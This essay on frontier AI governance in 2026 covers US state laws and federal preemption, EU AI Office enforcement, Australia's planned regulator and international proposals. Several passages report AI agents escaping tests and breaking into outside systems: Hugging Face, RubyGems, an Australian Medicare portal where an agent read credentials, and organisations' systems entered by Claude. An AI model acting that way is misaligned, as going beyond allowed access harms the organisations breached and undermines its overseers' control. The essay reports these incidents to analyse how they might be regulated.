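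In 1982 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that let a state official block takeover bids for certain companies, even when most of the shareholders lived in other states. A state that blocked a model's release nationwide would face the same objection. A ban on selling the model to the state's own residents would be easier to defend. In California, such a ban might work nearly as well as a nationwide one, since few labs would want to launch a product that nobody there could use.

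Compulsory disclosure can also violate the right to free speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handle hate speech and similar content. The AI laws should be less vulnerable to a free speech challenge, because the results of a weapons test are more factual and less political, but a developer could still bring one.

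### The federal campaign against state laws

Valid federal law preempts, or overrides, state law. Congress can preempt state laws by saying so in a statute, by regulating a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states, or by passing a law that conflicts with theirs. A president can't preempt state law by executive order without authority from a statute or the Constitution.

Congress has so far declined to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and it denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones,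 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The main lawsuits, brought by xAI and the Justice Department, challenged Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination in automated decisions. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a milder law based on notices. The lawsuits may have hurried the change, but Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the act from the time he signed it.

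The White House stopped, or helped to stop, a Utah bill without a lawsuit. The bill would have required safety plans and incident reports much like California's. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the administration told the leader of the state Senate in February that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there. Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to bring the bill back.

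The FTC tried a third approach in July, when it asked for comments on a policy statement that federal law already preempts state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement also doesn't bind the courts. The theory seems to apply poorly to the three frontier laws, which require plans and reports but don't control how a model answers. By the end of November, neither the FTC's theory nor the task force had led to a court ruling.

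A federal statute would be a far greater threat to the states. In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a House draft that would have preempted certain state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the preemption. The two then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of all three states' frontier laws.

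On 19 November Trahan proposed turning that ban into a minimum standard, so that more protective state laws would survive. She hasn't released the full text, and somebody would have to decide which laws count as more protective. The midterm elections helped her side, with Democrats winning at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither majority is large enough to override a veto, so a new federal law will probably need Trump's agreement.

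### One board for several states

The three states have almost the same statute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says they have in effect created a national compliance standard, because developers offer their models everywhere. But the three small agencies still have to look for the same few experts, and they can't freely share what they learn. New York's office may send incident reports to other government bodies, while the California and Illinois laws list as recipients only the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which probably means each state's own agencies.

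Mutual recognition would save some of this effort. Illinois could require auditors to be on California's list, which would give Illinois a check on them and give California's IVOs some legally required audits to perform. All three laws already provide for recognising equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, and legislators could extend this to other states' rules. Another Illinois bill would have gone further by accepting a developer's commitment to the European Union's safety requirements. States can usually arrange mutual recognition by passing matching laws. In 1985 the Supreme Court allowed Massachusetts and Connecticut to open their banking markets to each other this way.

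A single board with its own staff would probably need an interstate compact, a contract between states that each legislature enacts. The Constitution forbids compacts without Congress's consent, but since 1893 the Supreme Court has required consent only when a compact would increase the states' power at the federal government's expense. In 1978 it upheld a tax commission that Congress had not approved. Each member state could reject the commission's rules and leave at any time, and the commission had only powers that each state already had on its own.

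An AI board on those terms could run tests, certify auditors and recommend standards without Congress's consent, but it would have little power over a state that disagreed. In 2020 Colorado's Supreme Court held that a standard from an interstate insurance commission, which also lacked Congress's consent, couldn't override a Colorado statute.

A board that could hold back a model nationwide would almost certainly need Congress's consent. That consent could settle most of the legal doubts at once, because an approved compact generally has the force of federal law and Congress can authorise burdens on trade that states couldn't impose alone. Giving consent would also be a smaller task than building a federal agency. But it would require action from a Congress that has failed to pass its own frontier AI law, and usually the president's signature too.

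### Rules made by other states' voters

State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). That is a good reason for California to protect its own residents, but it is less clear why people in Ohio should live with rules they had no vote on.

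The usual reply is that Congress can overrule California, and SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation strengthens this reply, because senators from every part of the country chose not to stop the states. But rejecting the ban didn't amount to approving California's rules, and the vote came almost three months before SB 53 became law.

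Congress's silence since then is weaker evidence of consent. On Simmons's account, silence is consent only where objecting is easy. Congress can object only if both houses and the president agree, or if two-thirds of each house override a veto. The deadlock that left AI regulation to the states would also make it hard for Congress to correct a state's mistakes.

Ohioans can't vote on California's laws, but this hardly matters for disclosure rules. They can read the reports that California requires, and the rules burden them very little. If the states did nothing, Ohioans would live with decisions by a few companies, on which they have no vote either. The lack of a vote matters more for a veto, because a mistaken one could keep a useful medical or security model from people who couldn't vote out the officials responsible. A state that wants that power over other states' residents should have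 Congress's express approval, and until then it should limit any veto to sales within its own borders.

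## The EU AI Office and Australia's planned regulator: authority over companies based elsewhere

The European Union is home to few frontier developers, but any company that sells a general-purpose AI model to the EU's 450 million people has to follow its AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on these models through its AI Office. In November 2026, Australia announced a regulator that would work on the same principle, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website.

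### What the AI Act requires of developers

The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the member states' governments then approved it. The AI Office's mandate therefore comes from elected bodies and doesn't depend on companies' consent.

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) sets out developers' duties under the EU's AI law. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documents, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt its developer from these extra duties.

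The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois, so it covers more models. The duties began on 2 August 2025. Models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply, but labs replace their best models so quickly that this exception now covers few of the most capable ones.

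In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how to comply. Under its chapter on safety and security, signatories agree to write down which risks they consider unacceptable, go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, send the AI Office a report on each new model and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. Each developer sets its own limits, as under the American state laws, but in the EU a regulator can object that they are too loose.

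OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code went further than the act. Meta must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

### Sixty scientists who can raise an alarm

In June 2026 the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts to advise the AI Office. They serve for two years in a personal capacity, and most work at universities, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Their declarations of interest are public. Industry has seats on a separate advisory forum of 174 members, described in Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*. This separation is sensible because it keeps companies out of the group that raises alarms about their models.

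The scientific panel can send the Commission a formal alert if a simple majority of its members believe a model is dangerous enough to warrant one. According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model, or add it to the list of models with systemic risk. The Commission can also do nothing, so the panel has influence but no authority over developers.

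MLex reported in 2025 that the Commission was relying on the panel's alerts to spot violations during the year before it could enforce the rules itself. The Commission didn't appoint the panel until ten months into that year.

### What the AI Office can do, and what a board would still need

The Commission has had its full powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also order the developer to restrict the model's sale in the EU, or to withdraw or recall the model. A developer that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

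A governance board for frontier AI would need most of these powers and would also want some that the AI Office lacks. The AI Office doesn't certify auditors, developers don't need its approval before a launch, and it has no clear power to halt research. A committee of British MPs has called for a regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing as well as delay or prohibit deployment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

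If the company with the dangerous cyber model launched it next week, the AI Office would probably act too late. A signatory of the code would normally send its report on the model by launch day, and officials might notice the bad test result immediately. But before ordering a withdrawal, they would have to gather information, probably evaluate the model, and hear the company's side. A withdrawal weeks later would still be useful if the model ran on the company's own servers, but if the company had published the weights, anyone with a copy could keep using it. The threat of a large fine might be more effective than the order, since the company's lawyers would know about it before the launch.

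### The first investigations

The Commission began in late August by sending questions about safety and security to more than 30 developers, some of them Chinese. The first serious test of the act then involved OpenAI and Anthropic, because of the attack on Hugging Face and three cases in which Anthropic's Claude entered other organisations' systems during tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains that a testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the test environment and given Claude access to the real internet.

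*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both labs had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal questions. The Office asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the labs had changed their risk assessments. The replies arrived on 24 November.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month or possibly in January. Two days later, the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

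An earlier incident shows how much the AI Office depends on what companies choose to report. In May, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software package site. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI never filed an official report (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The act requires one for "serious incidents" but is vague about how serious an incident must be. Its definition covers deaths, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure, but an agent can break into a company without causing any of these. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that similar incidents in future may fall outside the rule. The code of practice is clearer, giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

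### Does the act reach models that are still in the lab?

The act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, so they could argue that the AI Office has no authority over what happened. Whether they are right also affects the AI Office's power to stop dangerous research.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, describes the act as product legislation built around the moment a company puts something on sale. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports Gori's view that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model that isn't on sale yet.

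The Commission's statements are hard to reconcile. It told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules wouldn't apply during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Under the official's reading, the AI Office could punish a company after an escape but couldn't inspect the unsafe test beforehand.

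The wording of the act gives the Commission a reasonable argument, because it requires developers to reduce systemic risks from the "development" of their models as well as from their sale and use. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research. But this duty belongs to the developer of a model on the market, so the Commission's case is fairly strong if the escaped agents ran on a model already on sale and much weaker if the company never released it.

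Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. That exception doesn't fit well either, because the act defines such a test as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI intended to try out its agents on Hugging Face. OpenAI could also point out that the attack began on 9 July, more than three weeks before the Commission had any power to fine it.

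Models that a lab keeps for its own use raise the same problem, and it lasts longer. The act's preamble says that the duties shouldn't apply to a model used purely for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. A lab could therefore give its most capable model only to its own researchers and argue that the AI Office had no authority over it. The Commission might reply that a model that writes the code for a lab's products is essential to them.

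The EU's courts would ultimately have to decide, and that could take years. The Parliament and the member states could settle the matter faster by amending the act to cover dangerous tests and internal use. They recently amended it in about eight months.

### Is the AI Office weak, slow or captured?

The AI Office is a weak regulator, judging by its resources and political backing. It had 140 staff in June 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is little more than one safety specialist for each company that received questions in August, and those 40 also have to write guidance and answer lawyers. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the act, told Soares that the office had the legal powers it needed but lacked resources, technical expertise and political backing.

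It is also slow. The act took more than five years to go from proposal to enforcement. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, with almost nothing about general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had to rewrite the proposal, which they did by the end of 2023. The duties did not start until August 2025, and the Commission had to wait another year to enforce them.

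Some of the delay was deliberate. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main obligations. The Commission refused, but that November it proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendments postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. They didn't postpone enforcement against developers of general-purpose models, which began on 2 August 2026.

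Companies and governments had tried to soften the rules for those models too. Documents that *Time* published in 2023 show that OpenAI lobbied the Commission to keep general models such as GPT-3 out of the high-risk category. Later that year France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules. Mistral had lobbied for lighter treatment, with help from Cédric O, an adviser to the company and former French digital minister. In 2025 the Trump administration wrote to the Commission to object to the code of practice.

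Carpenter and Moss would ask whether the industry intended to weaken the rules and whether it succeeded. It probably did both with the high-risk rules, although the Commission also had an innocent reason for some delay, since the technical standards that companies needed were late. The evidence is weaker for frontier models, because the binding duties took effect on schedule despite the three governments' campaign, and the Commission is now questioning two companies that signed its code.

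Pressure from Washington may be a greater danger. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates with the United States on trade, so the same leaders decide whether to fine OpenAI and whether to risk a tariff. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. In December 2025 his administration barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who championed those laws, from entering the country. If the Commission dropped its investigations under such pressure, the result would be much the same as capture, though the word would strictly apply only if the companies had asked for the pressure. An independent agency would find it easier to resist.

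### The Medicare incident and Australia's plan

Australia was relying on voluntary cooperation when an OpenAI agent got into one of its government websites. In December 2025, the government had decided to manage AI risks under existing laws rather than introduce the tougher rules it had planned, according to Reuters' *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025).

On 18 June 2026 an agent in OpenAI's internal training and testing environment was looking for figures on public spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. After it had trouble finding them, it entered non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, where it read internal files and login credentials and wrote some files, according to ABC Color's *Australia anuncia organismo regulador de la IA con capacidad punitiva* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence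 that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI didn't notice the breach until August. It told the government in September by emailing a public inbox, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman about a week before the government was formally informed. OpenAI has apologised for the breach and its slow response. The police haven't investigated because nobody formally reported a crime. It isn't clear whether the agent's actions broke any Australian law, according to McGuirk (2026) in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*.

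The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. On 10 November he announced that Australia would legislate for frontier AI and create a regulator to enforce the law. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place during development as well as after release
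- identify and manage serious risks
- let independent evaluators examine their models
- tell the government quickly about incidents
- publish a safety framework
- adapt when the standards change.

The first duty expressly includes development, so it would cover the gap the AI Office faces. The government is also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Under such a law, a company in OpenAI's position couldn't avoid liability merely by saying it hadn't intended the break-in.

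The Australian government hasn't decided which companies count as frontier developers, what counts as an incident, how quickly a company must report one or how large the penalties will be. It plans to introduce the bill in 2027 and hasn't set a date for the regulator to start work. The Australian Computer Society has asked where the people qualified to test these models will come from. The EU needs such people too, but Australia will probably find it harder to recruit them because its population is much smaller.

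In its final report, a parliamentary committee added detail to the plan, calling for evaluators inside the labs with the kind of access employees have, as Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains. Labs that train their models abroad could meet the requirement through partner safety institutes in other countries. The committee also wants to limit the use of a company's own incident reports to punish it. These limits would encourage honest reporting, but regulators would need to remain free to penalise what they discover independently, as the committee proposes.

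OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliament that they would welcome compulsory incident reporting, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Neither has yet had to accept a specific deadline or fine.

| | EU AI Office | Australia's planned regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises it? | The European Parliament and the member states' governments | Parliament, if it passes the 2027 bill |
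| Whom does it bind? | Developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market | Frontier companies that want to operate in Australia |
| What happens to a company that refuses? | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, or loss of the EU market | "Significant penalties", with the amounts undecided |
| Who can overrule it? | The Commission's leaders and the EU's courts | Undecided |
| Who pays? | Mainly the EU's taxpayers | Undecided |

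### Why companies comply, and when they leave

Both regulators rely on a country's right to decide what companies may sell to its residents. This gives them a legitimate claim over a lab in San Francisco, but only if the lab wants to sell in their markets. The threat of losing customers can be effective. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned four weeks later with new privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data and an age check.

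A rule can also change products sold far outside the jurisdiction that imposed it. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect. It is strongest when making separate versions for different places would be expensive. That is the case for safety work during training, because a lab usually trains a model once for the whole world. But a lab can keep a restriction on a finished model from affecting other markets by switching the model off for Europeans and selling it to everyone else.

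Companies sometimes withhold products from a market over its regulations, or threaten to leave. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU its new Llama models that could process images, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the threat within days. Facebook went further in Australia in February 2021, when it blocked all news there to protest against a law that would have made it pay publishers. The government amended the bill within a week, and Facebook restored the news.

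Australia has about 27 million people, so a lab could leave its market more easily than the EU's. Australia would have more leverage if its rules matched those of larger markets, because a lab that already satisfied the EU would save little by leaving. The committee recommended aligning with international standards where appropriate. Australia also hopes to attract labs to train their models there, and the committee wants security agencies to get early access in return, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). A lab training a model in Australia would find it much harder to ignore an Australian order, which could cover research as well as sales.

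The companies' home government can remove this leverage by blocking sales of a model abroad, because a foreign regulator then has no sales to set conditions on. *Five nations have issued a joint warning on advanced AI*, published by The Daily Aus, reports that American restrictions did this in June 2026 for Anthropic's two most powerful models.

### People outside the market

Americans had no vote on the AI Act, but a European restriction wouldn't take a model away from them. A mistaken veto would mostly harm Europeans, who can vote out the politicians responsible. This makes a veto over access to the regulator's own market fairer than a single American state's attempt to block a release nationwide.

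Rules about training are different because they shape the model that everyone receives. People outside Europe can comment on European consultations, and a few foreigners advise the AI Office, such as the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the scientific panel. None of them represents the people of another country. This lack of representation usually does outsiders little harm, since safer training benefits them too, but European requirements may also raise prices or delay releases for them.

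People in small, poor markets are in the weakest position. Kenya can't credibly threaten to exclude OpenAI, but it would bear the same risk if agents escaped again. Pooling several countries' markets, as LaForge and Orr propose, would give such governments more influence over the conditions companies must meet.

Controlling access to a market, even a large one, protects a country only indirectly against an escaped agent. OpenAI's agent could have reached the Medicare portal even if Australia had banned the company's products. Australia's best hope of preventing another break-in is that OpenAI values its Australian customers enough to follow Australian rules in its own laboratories.

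## The Manchester Compact and the United Nations: authority by agreement between states

A country that fears an AI agent will escape from a foreign laboratory needs help from the government where the laboratory is. Governments usually arrange such help by agreement, and they proposed several agreements on AI in the autumn of 2026. Britain wants the G20, a group of large economies, to adopt a "Manchester Compact", and more than 20 governments want the United Nations to consider a new institution. So far no international body can order an AI company to do anything.

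### How nuclear inspectors got their authority

The usual model for an international AI board is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. It has no direct authority over private companies. A state accepts inspections by treaty, then uses its own law to make companies cooperate.

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency to the UN in December 1953. The United States first negotiated with seven friendly countries, and the Soviet Union joined the talks later. The agency's statute took effect in July 1957. The statute gave inspectors access at all times to the places, records and people they needed, but only in projects that the agency had helped or where a state had asked for inspection. The agency therefore could not inspect most nuclear plants.

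The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made inspection of all nuclear material compulsory for the states without nuclear weapons that joined it. The agency published the standard terms for these inspections in 1972, more than 18 years after Eisenhower's speech.

Under a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, a state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, take samples and install seals and cameras. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from the inspectors until 1991. In 1997 the agency therefore drew up an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places, sometimes at a day's notice, but states can decline to sign it.

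In the United States, Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules require licensed companies to admit IAEA inspectors to plants that the American agreement covers. A company that refused would be breaking American law. The agreement excludes sites that the government considers important to national security.

If a state refuses an inspection, the inspectors can't force their way in. The agency's board of 35 states can call on the state to comply and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. North Korea refused an inspection in 1993, and the board reported the country to the Council that April. The Council only urged it to cooperate. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, but the Council didn't impose sanctions until after the country tested a bomb in 2006.

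An AI agency would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require inspections in the five states that tested a bomb before 1967, and the same exemption for leading AI powers would leave out the United States and China, where almost all the frontier labs are. The Chemical Weapons Convention is more encouraging because its inspectors visit private chemical plants in both countries, though American law lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security.

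Models are also harder to track than uranium, because anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them in hours. Inspectors could count chips and measure a data centre's power use, but they would have to test the model itself to learn whether it could carry out a cyber-attack.

If inspectors from such an agency found the dangerous cyber model a week before its release, they would report it to the agency's board, which would call on the US government to act. Only an order from the US government would delay the release. If the government refused, the board could go to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

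### Burnham's plan: agreement first, British law later

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister since July 2026, told MPs on 30 November that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. The letter behind his warning came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, which had found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times).

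Burnham wants the Manchester Compact to contain four "guardrails", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

- People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers must be open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI must serve the public, for example in medicine, and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

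AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20's leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that Britain takes over the G20 presidency in January and that Burnham hopes the leaders will adopt the Compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. He has admitted that the world can't wait that long to act.

The Compact wouldn't bind companies by itself. The G20 has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and its leaders' declarations aren't law. *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) notes that the group's 2019 AI principles were explicitly non-binding. Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (ABC Color, 2026) quotes him praising the small working groups that settled principles for each country to put into practice.

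That method can produce real rules. In 2009 the G20 created the Financial Stability Board, whose charter imposes no legal obligations, but many governments wrote its recommendations into their banking laws. Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, chaired it for seven years, and *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that he has proposed a "technology stability" board for AI. But the bank reforms had the advantage that governments had just paid for an enormous crash and the US government wanted stricter rules.

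Britain might get a declaration through the G20 without American support. South Africa did so in 2025, when the United States boycotted the summit and the other leaders adopted a text over its objections (Mohan (2025), in *India's message clear, trade should be trusted*). The White House then accused South Africa of weaponising its presidency. A Manchester Compact adopted this way would not include the United States, the government with the clearest authority over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

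Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. In that order, companies would face fewer conflicting rules and Britain would avoid a quarrel with Washington. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, thinks AISI's special access to American models partly explains why Britain stays close to the United States, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*.

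But British governments have tried this before. In November 2023 the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, told MPs that a bill would take about a year and that the next models would arrive within six months (The Independent's *Government not rushing into new AI laws, says Science Secretary*). A year later her Labour successor promised a law within the next year. Ministers then reportedly delayed it to please the Trump administration (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*). In September 2026 Britain still had no comprehensive AI law.

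That month Anthropic decided not to give AISI its model Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) calls this a first for a major model. Burnham's third guardrail would let independent experts check what developers do, but AISI can't currently require such checks even in Britain. Parliament could give it that power without waiting for Manchester, and Britain would have a stronger case abroad if it had already passed the kind of law it wants other countries to adopt.

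### The call for a new institution

On 21 September Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Leaders or ministers of 20 countries signed it, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. By the next day, when the Dutch government published the text, 21 countries had signed.

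Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent. Burnham's critics in Britain thought he should have signed. He replied that his G20 plan would bring together other initiatives, including Norway's.

The signatories called on companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. It is odd to ask this of companies, because only governments can make testing mandatory. The signatories could do that in their own countries, and the EU already has binding rules for developers. The signatories also called on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

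Their most ambitious idea was for UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reached certain capabilities. They didn't say which capabilities, or what the states would do once they met. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer something like the IAEA inside the UN. But he wants to leave its form open so that nobody rejects it just because of the UN connection, according to Enikos' *AI*. He presumably had Trump in mind.

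AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. It wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). The IAEA's history supports the claim that negotiations would take years. But governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate, and a country with no frontier labs has few existing powers over them.

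France hosted another attempt on 9 November. About 50 politicians, executives and researchers, including the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met by video, Arab48 reports. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the resulting Paris Call. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, also signed, but Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

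The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing test results that aren't sensitive, and to developing ways of shutting models down. The French presidency announced no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the Call lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The criticism is fair, although outsiders could compare companies if the signatories kept their promise to publish results.

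### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI (Hughes, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). He had also called the safety warnings a hoax. The same month he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

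He was more willing to deal with China directly. Later that week he and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

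The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American lab's agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack, and Washington would need a quick way to explain. But in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. The governments also can't use the channel for an incident that neither has noticed, and OpenAI took about two months to notice its agent's break-in at Medicare.

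Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release. That would be useful, but neither side has offered to let the other inspect its labs. Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" and said he would rather not open up American technology while his country was ahead (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

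In July 2025 China's Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai, and Xi promoted it at a summit that autumn. Beijing mainly emphasised sharing the benefits of AI with developing countries and coordinating standards. The promise of shared benefits appeals to governments that can't afford frontier models, but the proposal didn't give inspectors access to Chinese labs. The United States is also unlikely to accept a Chinese-led body as the judge of American models.

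If the two governments agreed on a limit, China could probably apply it faster than the United States. It already makes companies register many public AI services and assess their security before launch. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a formal treaty, and Congress would usually have to pass a law before the treaty bound private companies.

### Altman's forum and his appeal to the Security Council

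Altman's summer 2026 proposal for a forum to certify countries and companies tries to avoid this rivalry by putting the United States in charge. The forum could have real power over any country that needed its certificate to buy American chips or use American models. But that power would come from American control of the supply, and other countries would reasonably ask who would judge the American labs.

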